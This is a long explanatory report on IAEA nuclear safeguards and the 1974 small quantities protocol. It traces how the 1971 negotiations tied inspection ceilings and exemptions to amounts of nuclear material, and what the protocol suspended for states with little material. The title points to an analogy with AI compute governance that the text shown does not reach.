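# Small Quantities Protocols: Scaling Nuclear Safeguards to a State's Activity, and What This Suggests for States with Little AI Compute

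## What nuclear safeguards are and why small states were treated differently

Nuclear safeguards are the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, uses to verify that states keep their nuclear material out of weapons. Each government reports the uranium, plutonium and thorium it holds, and inspectors count, measure, seal and film enough of it to judge whether the reports are right. On 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to a report by the IAEA's Director General. A large share of these states have no reactor and almost no nuclear material. In 1974 the IAEA issued a standard small quantities protocol (SQP) for such states. It is a short addition to the safeguards agreement that suspends most of the agreement's detailed procedures while the state has little or no nuclear material.

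### The treaty duty

The obligation to accept safeguards comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. Five parties (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty does not require them to accept safeguards, though each has voluntarily accepted some. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.

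Article III.1 adds verification to that promise. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept safeguards on all "source material" (essentially natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium) and "special fissionable material" (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) in all its peaceful nuclear activities, on its territory or anywhere else under its control. The obligation has no lower limit, so a state with a gram of plutonium, or none, gives the same undertaking as a state with a tonne.

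The timetable is also the same for every state. According to a 2002 IAEA booklet for governments, a state must open negotiations with the agency no later than the day it deposits its ratification of the treaty, and must finish within 18 months. In September 2002, 49 of the 182 non-nuclear-weapon parties still had no safeguards agreement in force, among them Chad, the Comoros and Vanuatu. They had a practical reason to conclude one, since a country that wants a research reactor needs the agreement first. Under Article III.2, no party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards.

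### What a comprehensive safeguards agreement requires

In 1971 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the body of member states that oversees its work, approved a model for these agreements, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces it. An agreement on this model is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Part I contains the basic undertaking to accept safeguards on everything. The SQP affects Part II, which contains the procedures.

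The state must first set up a national system to account for and control its nuclear material. The system divides the country's holdings into "material balance areas", zones where records of what came in and what went out show how much material should be left. It needs instruments to measure the material, estimates of measurement error, rules for taking a physical inventory, and records kept for at least five years. The IAEA checks the state's accounts, partly with its own measurements.

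The state then sends the IAEA an initial report listing all the nuclear material in the country, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. The IAEA builds its own inventory for the country from this report, so every later figure depends on it. To keep the inventory current, the state reports when material arrives, leaves or changes form, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurs. After each physical stocktaking, it also sends a balance comparing the amount of material expected from its records with the amount found.

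These accounts do not cover all uranium and thorium. Full procedures apply only once the material is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. Ore in a mine does not count, and the state only has to report certain imports and exports of less refined material. A country can therefore mine a lot of uranium and still have very little nuclear material subject to full procedures.

The state must also provide design information for each facility. A facility is a reactor, a fuel-cycle plant, a separate store, or any other place where more than one effective kilogram (a unit that weights nuclear material by type and enrichment) is customarily used. The design information covers the facility's layout and capacity, how material moves through it, and the operator's accounting methods. The state must submit it as early as possible before any nuclear material enters the facility. The IAEA uses it to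 choose the "strategic points" where measurements or cameras will be most informative.

Then there are the inspections, which INFCIRC/153 sorts by purpose:

- Ad hoc inspections check the initial report and later changes to the situation it described, and identify material entering or leaving the country.
- Routine inspections compare reports with records and verify that the material is where the books put it, in the right amount. Inspectors may go only to the agreed strategic points and to the records.
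- Special inspections are for the case where the IAEA finds the state's information inadequate. They can reach additional places, but the IAEA has to consult the state and obtain its agreement to the extra access, with the Board as the recourse if the two disagree.

The last step in safeguards is the safeguards conclusion, the IAEA's yearly finding on whether a state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. Other governments want this finding most, and its reliability depends on the information the IAEA receives. In January 2026, for instance, the IAEA (2026) told Iran in a letter that without declarations, reports and access to the affected facilities, it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material. The IAEA lacked the information to tell whether Iran had diverted any, and it did not accuse Iran of doing so.

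### Declared material, undeclared material and how much is enough for a bomb

Accounts can be checked only for what is in them. Material that a government has reported and placed under safeguards is declared. In its *Safeguards Glossary* the IAEA (2022) defines undeclared material as material that a state was required to declare and did not. A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers both, since the undertaking extends to all material and not merely to what a state chooses to report. The procedures of 1971, however, were much better suited to the declared kind. (The definition has an odd consequence for small states. If a protocol lifts the duty to report some material, then on a literal reading that material is not "undeclared" when it goes unreported, though the IAEA knows no more about it than if it were.)

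Iraq exposed the gap by running a secret weapons programme while its comprehensive safeguards agreement was in force. The main legal response was the Additional Protocol, a separate, voluntary agreement based on a model text that the Board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it sends the IAEA a broader declaration, covering its fuel-cycle activities as a whole, not just its nuclear material, and gives inspectors access to any place on a nuclear site and to other locations connected with the fuel cycle.

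The IAEA's safeguards conclusions therefore come in a stronger and a weaker form. If a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, and the IAEA has finished evaluating it and found no sign of diversion or of anything hidden, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. For other states with a comprehensive agreement, it can normally conclude only that declared material did. An EU statement to the Board on the results for 2025 counted 75 states in the first group and 63 more that had both instruments but were still being evaluated. For another 32 states, which had no Additional Protocol, the IAEA also reached only the weaker conclusion, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the same results. The IAEA drew no conclusion for 11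 states that still had an SQP based on the 1974 text, or for three NPT parties that had not yet brought a safeguards agreement into force.

How much missing material would matter? INFCIRC/153 makes the aim the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities", and the IAEA has put numbers on the phrase. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the making of one nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It allows for losses in processing, so it is larger than the amount that ends up in the device, and it is not the same thing as a critical mass. The IAEA's glossary pairs these amounts with estimates of how long it would take to turn each material into metal weapon components:

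| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a pure compound; 1–3 months in irradiated fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium | 3–12 months |
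| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The times assume that all the necessary plants already exist and that the processes have been tested. Most countries are far from meeting these conditions.

### Two states under one set of rules

Two hypothetical non-nuclear-weapon states have identical safeguards agreements. The first has a full fuel cycle, in which it converts and enriches uranium, makes fuel, runs reactors and reprocesses the spent fuel to recover plutonium. The second state's only nuclear material is five grams of plutonium in a sealed neutron source at a university physics department.

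The first state needs all of the procedures. Suppose its reprocessing plant separates 800 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. The measurement error could then be as large as 8 kg, which is one significant quantity, so an operator could in principle remove enough plutonium for a bomb and the loss would be hidden within the error. Detecting this would take frequent reports, cameras and inspectors on site.

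The second state would need 1,600 such neutron sources to reach a significant quantity. On paper, its government must still have a national accounting system, including procedures for evaluating differences between shippers' and receivers' measurements. It must also submit an initial report and periodically take inventory of a single object. INFCIRC/153 caps routine inspections at one a year for a place this small, but even one inspection means sending someone to confirm that the source is still in a physics department cupboard.

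One such trip would hardly matter, but many states are in this position. In its 2002 booklet, the IAEA counted 70 states, plus Taiwan, with facilities under routine inspection, and more than 120 with little or no nuclear material. Its inspectors spent a little over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reported, and it drew conclusions for 189 states that year. Shared equally, that is about 74 days per state. A country with a reprocessing plant needs far more than that, while the physics department needs about one. Days spent checking five grams also leave inspectors less time for other work, including looking after equipment. In 2025, the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

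The case for treating the second state differently is strong for declared material but weaker for undeclared material. The figure of five grams is the state's own declaration, and an inspector who checks it learns little about whether there is a workshop somewhere else. This could be a further reason to skip the visit, but it could equally be a reason to keep the right to visit, and to visit somewhere other than the physics department.

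### Duty, effort and money

Three aspects of safeguards might grow with a state's nuclear activity, and so could be lighter for a small state. They are easy to confuse. The first is the legal duty, meaning what the state must do and what it must allow. The second is the inspection effort, meaning what the IAEA does to verify the state's reports, and the third is the money involved.

The basic legal undertaking is the same however much nuclear activity a state has, since it covers all nuclear material in every non-nuclear-weapon state. The procedural duties grow with activity to some extent automatically, because a state without a facility has no design information to send, and a state where no material moves has no changes to report. A small quantities protocol (SQP) goes further by suspending most of the procedures for states below a threshold, while leaving the basic undertaking in place.

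Inspection effort was always meant to vary. The IAEA describes effort in the field by how often and how thoroughly inspectors carry out an activity. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA must concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle that involve material from which weapons could readily be made, minimize its work elsewhere, and keep routine inspections to the minimum that is still effective. The document also contains formulas that tie the maximum inspection effort to the amount of nuclear material.

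Choosing not to inspect a state and suspending its duty to admit inspectors can look the same in practice, because no inspector turns up in either case. But if the IAEA has only chosen not to inspect, it can change its mind when something looks odd. Once the duty is suspended, that choice is no longer the IAEA's. Under the 1974 text of the SQP, a state did not have to send an initial report or give access for inspections, so the IAEA had given up a large part of its means of finding out whether the state still qualified for the lighter treatment.

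Under paragraph 15 of INFCIRC/153, as reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the IAEA and a member state each pay their own costs of carrying out a safeguards agreement. If a specific request from the IAEA causes the state extraordinary expense, the IAEA reimburses it, provided the IAEA agreed to do so beforehand. A state outside the IAEA must refund everything the IAEA spends on safeguards under its agreement. Neither arrangement bases payment on the number of kilograms of nuclear material, and the paragraph doesn't specify how members divide the IAEA's costs among themselves.

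In practice, a state's costs still tend to rise with its activity, because a plant that handles tonnes of material has more to measure and report than a laboratory with a few grams. They do not fall to zero, because even a state with one item to report needs an official who has learned the forms. A lighter regime therefore mostly saves a small member state its own officials' time, while a small state outside the IAEA also avoids paying for the inspector's trip.

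## 1970 to 1971: how inspection effort was tied to the amount of nuclear material

States with large nuclear industries pressed hardest for the limits on inspection in INFCIRC/153. States with almost no nuclear material also took part in the talks, but they mainly wanted a quick result and low costs.

When the NPT entered into force in March 1970, the IAEA had no model for an agreement covering a whole country. Its existing rules, set out in *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), applied to particular plants and consignments of material, mostly ones a state had received from abroad. On 1 and 2 April the Board set up a Safeguards Committee, open to every member state, to work out what the new agreements should contain. Spain, with India's help, tried to have the committee revise the old rules as well. The United States prevented this, but its diplomats in Vienna noticed that Japan, Australia,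 South Africa and even Italy sympathised with Spain. They predicted in the US State Department's *Telegram 1930 From the Embassy in Austria to the Department of State* (1970) that many delegations would press for changes to the system anyway.

The committee met 82 times between June 1970 and 10 March 1971, with nearly 50 states taking part. According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Ready for negotiation* (1971), it reached consensus on every difficult legal and technical point without a vote. The result was INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*.

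In *Safeguards*, a collection of five delegates' recollections, the West German delegate Ungerer (1971) described how far apart the delegations were at the start. States that had ratified the treaty and had no significant nuclear activities wanted to finish before its deadlines. States with significant activities had signed but would ratify only if they found the safeguards acceptable. States that had not signed, and a number of developing countries that had, mostly wanted to avoid paying. Peter Kelly, a British delegate, named the frequency of inspections and the financing in the same collection as the problems that had seemed insoluble. Delegates eventually settled such problems in the lounge and in nearby restaurants.

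### Why industrial states wanted a ceiling

West Germany and Japan had signed the NPT but not ratified it, which gave them leverage. Ungerer thought that if the committee had failed, ratification would have become difficult or impossible in several countries.

Their main worry was commercial. *The IAEA Enters a New Era* (1971), a secret CIA memorandum written the month the committee finished, reported a fear that the nuclear-weapon states would use safeguards to spy on other countries' nuclear industries while keeping their own plants closed to inspectors. The United States and the United Kingdom had tried to calm this fear in 1967 by offering to open some of their installations, but the Soviet Union made no such offer. In late 1970 Japan complained that IAEA staff seemed to be looking into matters unrelated to diversion.

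Several provisions address this worry, including the confidentiality rules and the restriction of routine inspectors to agreed strategic points. A ceiling on inspection time also helps, because an inspector who spends fewer days in a plant sees less of how it works. Ungerer listed the ceilings among the guarantees against undue interference and said these guarantees mattered most to states whose nuclear activities the treaty would affect in practice.

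Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company focused more on how to verify a state's accounts. He thought sending inspectors was only one way to do this, and perhaps not the most reliable. He preferred statistical analysis of how material flowed through the fuel cycle. He also wanted "complete equality of treatment". Equality mattered because Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, already inspected plants in West Germany and its other member states. States outside any such regional system wanted the IAEA to treat them the same way as Euratom's members.

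The United States' priority was instead for inspectors to be able to arrive at short notice and stay continuously where they needed to keep track of the material. The CIA analysts thought it had achieved this. Japan and West Germany would have liked longer notice. The final text sets the notice period at 24 hours for plants and sealed stores with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week for everything else.

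The 1968 rules had given industrial states little protection. For reactors, an IAEA table set the maximum number of routine visits a year. It allowed none for a reactor with up to one effective kilogram and rose in steps to 12, but above 60 effective kilograms inspectors had a right of access at all times. At reprocessing and fuel plants, they had that right from five effective kilograms. The table did not limit how long each visit lasted. Myron Kratzer, the American contributor to the 1971 collection, wrote that committee members widely wanted the new text to be more specific about the pattern and duration of inspections.

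The committee settled on a scale for sharing safeguards costs that had little to do with nuclear material. Developing countries insisted on paying no more than 16.9% of the safeguards budget until a review in 1975, and American law kept the United States from paying more than a third of inspection expenses. According to the CIA, the advanced non-nuclear-weapon states, which expected to receive over half of all inspections, felt that these limits would force them to pay an unfair share. Cost therefore gave these states, which already expected the most inspection, a second reason to want it limited.

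### The effective kilogram

To tie inspection to the amount of nuclear material, the committee needed a way of adding up very different materials. Ten tonnes of natural uranium and a kilogram of plutonium are both nuclear material, but adding their weights would tell an inspector almost nothing. The committee kept the unit that the IAEA already used. Under paragraph 104, effective kilograms come from the following rules:

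- For plutonium, take its weight in kilograms.
- For uranium enriched to 1% or more, multiply its weight in kilograms by the square of its enrichment, written as a fraction.
- For uranium between 0.5% and 1%, which includes natural uranium, multiply its weight by 0.0001.
- For uranium at 0.5% or below, and for thorium, multiply its weight by 0.00005.

The most important part of the formula is that it squares the enrichment. A tonne of uranium at 4% enrichment, typical of power reactor fuel, contains 40 kg of uranium-235 and counts as 1,000 × 0.04², or 1.6 effective kilograms. If an enrichment plant could concentrate all of that uranium-235 into uranium at 90%, there would be only about 44 kg of uranium, but it would count as 36 effective kilograms. The count would rise more than twentyfold with the same amount of uranium-235, because the material would be much closer to what a weapon needs.

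This weighting quantifies the instruction in paragraph 6(c) to concentrate on material that could readily be used in weapons. The paragraph allows less verification of other material, provided this does not hamper the IAEA in applying safeguards.

The agreement uses this unit throughout. A state must give advance notice of imports or exports of more than one effective kilogram, whether in one shipment or in a series of smaller shipments to or from the same country within three months. The same threshold determines whether some places that have nuclear material count as facilities. Under paragraph 106, a laboratory that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram is a facility and must give the IAEA design information. A laboratory that customarily uses one effective kilogram or less only has to provide a general description of where it is and how it uses and accounts for the material.

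The threshold doesn't matter for reactors. Paragraph 106 defines every reactor as a facility, however little fuel it contains, and does the same for critical facilities (assemblies that can sustain a chain reaction), conversion plants, fuel fabrication plants, reprocessing plants, enrichment plants and separate stores. The 1968 rules were more lenient, exempting material in reactors of less than three thermal megawatts as long as the exempted reactors in a country did not exceed six megawatts in total. INFCIRC/153 has no such exemption, so a state with even one tiny research reactor has a facility to declare under it.

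### The ceilings on routine inspection

Paragraph 79 allows at most one routine inspection a year for a facility, or a material balance area outside any facility, with up to five effective kilograms of nuclear material. This amount is the larger of the material on site and the material that leaves the plant in a year when it runs at its nominal capacity.

How dangerous five effective kilograms is depends on the material. For plutonium, it is 5 kg, which is less than one significant quantity. For uranium enriched to 20%, it is 125 kg, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235, exactly one significant quantity. For natural uranium, it is 50 tonnes, or five significant quantities, though a state would need a reactor or an enrichment plant to turn any of that into weapons material.

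Above five effective kilograms, paragraph 80 sets ceilings in man-days. A man-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours, and 300 of them make a man-year. In these formulas, E is the facility's content or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is larger:

- A reactor or sealed store has a ceiling of one-sixth of a man-year, or 50 man-days.
- Any other plant with plutonium, or with uranium enriched above 5%, has a ceiling of 30 × √E man-days. If this comes to less than 1.5 man-years (450 man-days), the ceiling is 450.
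- All remaining plants have a ceiling of one-third of a man-year plus 0.4 × E man-days, or 100 + 0.4E.

The table applies these rules to some hypothetical plants.

| Plant | E | Ceiling in man-days a year | Man-days per effective kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor with 100 tonnes of uranium at 3% | 90 | 50 | 0.56 |
| Plutonium plant, 6 kg | 6 | 450 | 75 |
| Plutonium plant, 225 kg | 225 | 450 | 2 |
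| Plutonium plant, 400 kg | 400 | 600 | 1.5 |
| Plutonium plant, 10 tonnes | 10,000 | 3,000 | 0.3 |
| Fuel plant, 50 tonnes of uranium at 4% | 80 | 132 | 1.65 |
| Fuel plant, 500 tonnes of uranium at 4% | 800 | 420 | 0.53 |

Total inspection effort can rise with activity, but the effort allowed per effective kilogram falls. The plutonium plant with E = 10,000 has 25 times as much material as the one with E = 400, but inspectors may spend only five times as long there. The effort allowed per effective kilogram also falls at fuel plants, though less sharply. Their ceiling includes a fixed 100 man-days, which is spread over more material as a plant grows, so the ceiling per effective kilogram falls towards 0.4 man-days.

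The power reactor gained most from the change. At 90 effective kilograms, it would have been open to inspectors at all times under the 1968 rules, but INFCIRC/153 allows at most 50 man-days of routine inspection a year. Plutonium plants gained much less. Keeping one inspector in a plant around the clock takes three man-days a day, or 1,095 a year, and the ceiling reaches that figure when E is about 1,330. Kratzer could therefore say that the formula still permits continuous access to a commercial-size reprocessing plant. The core of the compromise seems to be that the industrial states got a fixed and fairly low limit for power reactors, which they expected to build in large numbers, while the United States kept a nearly permanent inspector presence where plutonium was being separated.

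Kratzer, Ungerer and Imai did not explain why the committee chose a square root, or why it multiplied by 30. Some of an inspector's work does not depend on quantity, so it is sensible for the effort per kilogram on that work to fall. Checking a seal or a camera over a doorway takes about as long whether there are 400 kg of plutonium behind the door or ten tonnes. But measurement error grows with quantity. With an error of 1%, the uncertainty is half a significant quantity for 400 kg and more than twelve for ten tonnes. Extra inspector days on the scale that the formula allows would not make up the difference, though better instruments might. Kratzer wrote that the IAEA would have to use its resources efficiently to work within these limits, and he pointed to seals and tamper-proof instruments as ways of reducing the need for inspectors.

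The formulas also produce some odd results. When a plutonium laboratory's holdings rise from 5 to 6 kg, its ceiling jumps from one visit a year to 450 man-days, because above 5 kg the ceiling is at least 1.5 man-years. An operator near 5 kg therefore has a good reason not to exceed it. And since the formula applies to each plant separately, four plutonium plants with 100 kg each have a combined ceiling of 1,800 man-days, while a single plant with 400 kg has a ceiling of 600.

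The IAEA can pool the man-days for all the facilities of one class in a state and divide them among those facilities as it likes. In a state with ten reactors, it has 500 man-days and could use 100 of them at one site. If the state thinks inspectors are concentrating unduly on particular facilities, paragraph 82 entitles it to a consultation but not a veto.

Suppose this state with ten reactors also has the 500-tonne fuel plant and the 10-tonne plutonium plant from the table. Its total ceiling is 500 + 420 + 3,000 = 3,920 man-days a year, about three-quarters of it for the plutonium plant. The state with five grams of plutonium in a physics department has a ceiling of one visit.

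These limits soon became law in individual countries. East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), printed a safeguards agreement with the same threshold of five effective kilograms. It also had the same principle for larger plants, that inspection should be no more intensive than needed to keep track of the material.

### What decides the actual effort

All of these figures are maximums. Under paragraph 78, the IAEA must keep routine inspections to the minimum that is still effective, and paragraph 81 lists what it should consider when setting the actual amount of inspection at a facility.

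The IAEA considers the material's form, how enriched it is, and how easily someone could get at it. Form matters because sealed fuel assemblies can be counted, while powders and liquids have to be weighed and sampled. The IAEA judges the state's own accounting by whether the national authority is independent of the plant operators, whether reports arrive promptly and agree with what inspectors find, and how much material the books fail to account for. It also considers the makeup of the country's fuel cycle, its nuclear trade with other states, and technical progress in safeguards, such as better sampling methods.

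Two plants with the same E can therefore receive quite different amounts of inspection. A state can reduce its inspections by keeping good accounts, which suited West Germany because Euratom already kept accounts and carried out inspections there. Imported material can also need less inspection, because the IAEA has less to establish if it has already verified the shipment in the exporting country.

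The list does not include a government's intentions, its alliances or its relations with its neighbours. This was valuable to states that worried about discrimination, because differences in treatment would have to come from features of the plants, the material, the accounts or the fuel cycle, and any state with the same features could claim the same treatment. But the IAEA had no explicit basis for doing more routine inspection in a country simply because it found that country suspicious. It could use special inspections in such cases, which fall outside the ceilings but have to begin with a consultation.

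Imai was not fully satisfied with the result. He wondered whether more time might have changed the paragraphs on inspection frequency, and he admitted that delegates had not always understood the text they were writing in the same way. Larrimore, in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, recalls that NPT states with large nuclear programmes still felt over-inspected in the 1990s. In the Euratom countries, where IAEA and Euratom inspectors had come to compete, the two organizations agreed on a more efficient arrangement called the New Partnership Approach.

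### Exemptions for small amounts

The ceilings limit inspections but not reporting, which a state must do for all material under safeguards, however little it has. A state with small holdings could get relief from reporting only through paragraph 37, which requires the IAEA to exempt material from safeguards at the state's request, up to fixed limits for the whole country. The committee carried these limits over from the 1968 rules.

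A state may have exemptions for up to one kilogram of special fissionable material, 10 tonnes of natural uranium and depleted uranium above 0.5% combined, 20 tonnes of uranium depleted to 0.5% or below, and 20 tonnes of thorium. It can use all of these allowances at once.

The one-kilogram allowance in paragraph 37 is measured differently from an effective kilogram, though the two are easy to confuse. Both rules count plutonium by weight. For uranium enriched to 20% or more, paragraph 37 multiplies the weight by the enrichment, while the effective kilogram formula multiplies it by the square of the enrichment. Below 20%, paragraph 37 multiplies the weight by five times the square of the enrichment, so low-enriched uranium uses up the allowance five times as fast as it adds effective kilograms.

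| Material | Amount that makes one effective kilogram (paragraph 104) | Most that a state can exempt (paragraph 37) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 1 kg |
| Uranium at 90% | 1.23 kg | 1.11 kg |
| Uranium at 20% | 25 kg | 5 kg |
| Uranium at 4% | 625 kg | 125 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Uranium depleted to 0.5% or below | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |

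The first four rows share a single allowance, so a state that exempts 125 kg of uranium enriched to 4% cannot also exempt any plutonium.

Uranium enriched to 4% reaches the exemption limit at 125 kg, since 125 × 5 × 0.04² = 1. That amount is only a fifth of an effective kilogram. A laboratory with 300 kg of the same uranium would be too small to count as a facility, but the state could not exempt all 300 kg.

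The exemption is strict for enriched uranium and plutonium and generous for natural uranium and thorium. The 125 kg of enriched uranium contains 5 kg of uranium-235, a fifteenth of a significant quantity, and a kilogram of plutonium is an eighth of one. But 10 tonnes of natural uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium is a whole significant quantity by the IAEA's present figures. The generous limits are defensible as long as the state has no reactor or enrichment plant, because it needs one to turn the material into something usable in a weapon. The exemption therefore relies on the IAEA knowing whether the state has either.

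In 1974 the IAEA used the same limits to decide which states qualified for an SQP, but an exemption works differently. The state has to request it, and INFCIRC/153 treats it as an inventory change that deducts material already on the state's books, so the IAEA learns what the material is before it stops tracking it. Safeguards apply again if the state later wants to process or store the exempted material together with safeguarded material.

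## 1974 to 1990: the first small quantities protocol and what it suspended

An exemption under paragraph 37 freed a state from reporting on particular material, but the state still had to keep accounts, send an initial report and admit inspectors. The small quantities protocol went much further. The IAEA published a standard text for it on 22 August 1974, in GOV/INF/276. Annex A, the *Standard Text of an Agreement*, turned INFCIRC/153 into a form with blanks for the state's name. Annex B, a single page, was the accompanying protocol.

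The IAEA had already been using this wording for two years. Nepal signed a protocol in March 1972 that lists the same articles and sets the same notice period as Annex B. In the copy the IAEA published as INFCIRC/186, the one real difference is an extra clause about Article 15, which covers who pays for safeguards. The clause lets Nepal and the IAEA put off working out payment arrangements until they need them.

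### The two conditions

A state could have the protocol until it had either of two things in its peaceful nuclear activities, on its territory or under its control anywhere:

- more nuclear material than the paragraph 37 limit for that type of material, or
- any nuclear material in a facility.

The second condition concerns only nuclear material, so a state could finish building a reactor and keep its protocol as long as it had not brought in the fuel.

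The two conditions also interact oddly. A state could hold the full allowances of plutonium, natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium at once, each of which is exactly one effective kilogram. A laboratory that customarily used all four would therefore count as a facility, and the state would lose its protocol. If the state split them among four laboratories, one in each, it would keep the protocol, though the material would be harder to guard.

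### What stayed in force

While a state met both conditions, the protocol suspended all of Part II of the agreement except five articles.

| Number in the protocol | Number in Annex A | What the article provides |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 33 | Safeguards do not apply to material in mining or ore processing |
| 33 | 34 | The state reports certain imports and exports of less refined uranium and thorium; purer material comes under the other procedures |
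| 38 | 39 | The state and the IAEA agree on "Subsidiary Arrangements", the detailed rules for applying the agreement |
| 41 | 42 | The state provides design information on its facilities |
| 90 | 91 | Rules on when responsibility for material passes from the exporting state to the importing state |

The article numbers differ because Annex A includes an optional article on any earlier safeguards agreements the state may have. The protocol is numbered as if the state has left this article out, as the IAEA explained in *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) when it published the revised protocol. Nepal's agreement fits this explanation, since its definitions are in Article 97 and those of Annex A are in Article 98. The difference can mislead readers because the protocol takes its limits from "Article 36", but in Annex A the limits are in Article 37, and Article 36 is about gram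 quantities in instruments.

Of the five articles, only Article 33 created regular work. The state could combine its reports under this article into one a year, and the protocol required a similar annual report on imports and exports of purer material. The protocol set no date for either report. The IAEA would therefore learn about material that crossed the border, though perhaps a year late, but not about material the state already had when the agreement entered into force.

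### What the protocol suspended

The suspension had these effects:

- The state did not have to send an initial report, so the IAEA had no inventory for the country. It also did not have to send the later reports on changes and stocktaking.
- It did not have to follow the detailed rules on measurement and record-keeping.
- It did not have to send a special report if it lost nuclear material.
- It did not have to give advance notice of shipments above one effective kilogram.
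- The IAEA could not carry out ad hoc, routine or special inspections, and it could not visit a facility to check its design.

All of Part I stayed in force. The state still accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, and the IAEA still had the right and the obligation to ensure they were applied. The state also had to maintain a national accounting system, although the protocol suspended the article specifying what that system should contain.

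In practice, Part I required little without Part II. Its articles on information and exports oblige the state to do what Part II specifies. Another article obliges the state to help inspectors, but the right to send them is in Part II.

### A state with nine tonnes of uranium builds a reactor

Suppose a state has 9 tonnes of natural uranium in a government laboratory when its agreement and protocol enter into force in 1975. The uranium is below the 10-tonne limit. It comes to 0.9 effective kilograms, so the laboratory is not a facility. (Keeping the uranium in a separate store would disqualify the state, because every separate store is a facility.) The state then builds a research reactor that will use this uranium as fuel.

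| Date | Event | What the state must tell the IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | The agreement and protocol enter into force | Nothing about the 9 tonnes |
| 1980 | The government decides to build the reactor | Nothing |
| 1981 to 1984 | Construction | Nothing by any fixed date |
| 1 January 1985 | Six months before the first fuel goes in | That it will put nuclear material in a facility |
| 1 July 1985 | Fuel enters the reactor | Everything that Part II requires, since the protocol no longer applies |

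The state's duty during construction is vague. Article 41 stays in force, so the state still has a general duty to provide design information early. But the article leaves the time limits to the Subsidiary Arrangements, and the six-month notice is meant to give the two sides time to conclude these. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Board Closes Safeguards Loophole* (2005) reported that the IAEA could not require early design information from states with the original protocol, or check the status of a planned facility.

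The state may have to give notice earlier if it needs more uranium. If the reactor takes 14 tonnes and the state buys the other 5 tonnes in 1983, the purchase puts it over the 10-tonne limit. The state must notify the IAEA "sufficiently in advance" of exceeding the limit, but the protocol does not say how long that is. Part II would apply in full from the day the state went over the limit, two years before the reactor started.

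Six months' notice covers both the 90 days that Annex A sets as a target for bringing Subsidiary Arrangements into force and the 30 days a state has to answer when the IAEA proposes an inspector. Because a reactor cannot make plutonium without fuel, a state that follows the rules will also have told the IAEA about the reactor before it can produce any. But by then the building is probably complete. The IAEA can still choose where to put cameras and seals, but it is too late to ask for a layout that would make the fuel easier to track.

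The deadline for the initial report is a smaller problem. It depends on the month the agreement entered into force, ten years earlier. Annex B doesn't set a new deadline, so the state and the IAEA would presumably have to agree on one.

Without the protocol, the IAEA could make no more than one routine inspection a year with 0.9 effective kilograms in the reactor, at least until plutonium builds up in the fuel. The larger change would be in what the IAEA knows, because it would have an inventory and a description of the reactor. It could also seek a special inspection if something seemed inconsistent.

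Saudi Arabia later came close to having to give up its protocol. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* noted that the country would have to do so before importing fuel for its first research reactor.

### How the limits compare with a bomb's worth of material

The table compares the most that a state could hold under the protocol with the IAEA's significant quantities.

| Material | Most that a state could hold | Significant quantity | Limit as a share of a significant quantity |
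|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 8 kg | 1/8 |
| Uranium at 90% | 1.11 kg, with 1 kg of uranium-235 | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1/25 |
| Uranium at 20% | 5 kg, with 1 kg of uranium-235 | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1/25 |
| Uranium at 4% | 125 kg, with 5 kg of uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1/15 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 1 |
| Uranium depleted to 0.5% or below | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 1 |
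| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 1 |

A state could use every allowance in full, taking the first as plutonium, and still qualify with a total of 3⅛ significant quantities. Only the plutonium, an eighth of a significant quantity, could be used in a weapon without first being processed in a reactor or an enrichment plant. But under the protocol, the IAEA had no right to check whether a state had built either.

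The plutonium figure also depends on how much a bomb requires. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed cutting the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. One kilogram of plutonium would then be about one significant quantity. The IAEA has kept its figure of 8 kg.

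The limits apply to each state separately, with no limit on the combined total. A hundred states with just under 1 kg of plutonium each would together have almost 100 kg. That is about twelve significant quantities by the IAEA's figure, or about a hundred by the Natural Resources Defense Council's. If each state also had just under 10 tonnes of natural uranium, that would add nearly a hundred significant quantities by the IAEA's figure.

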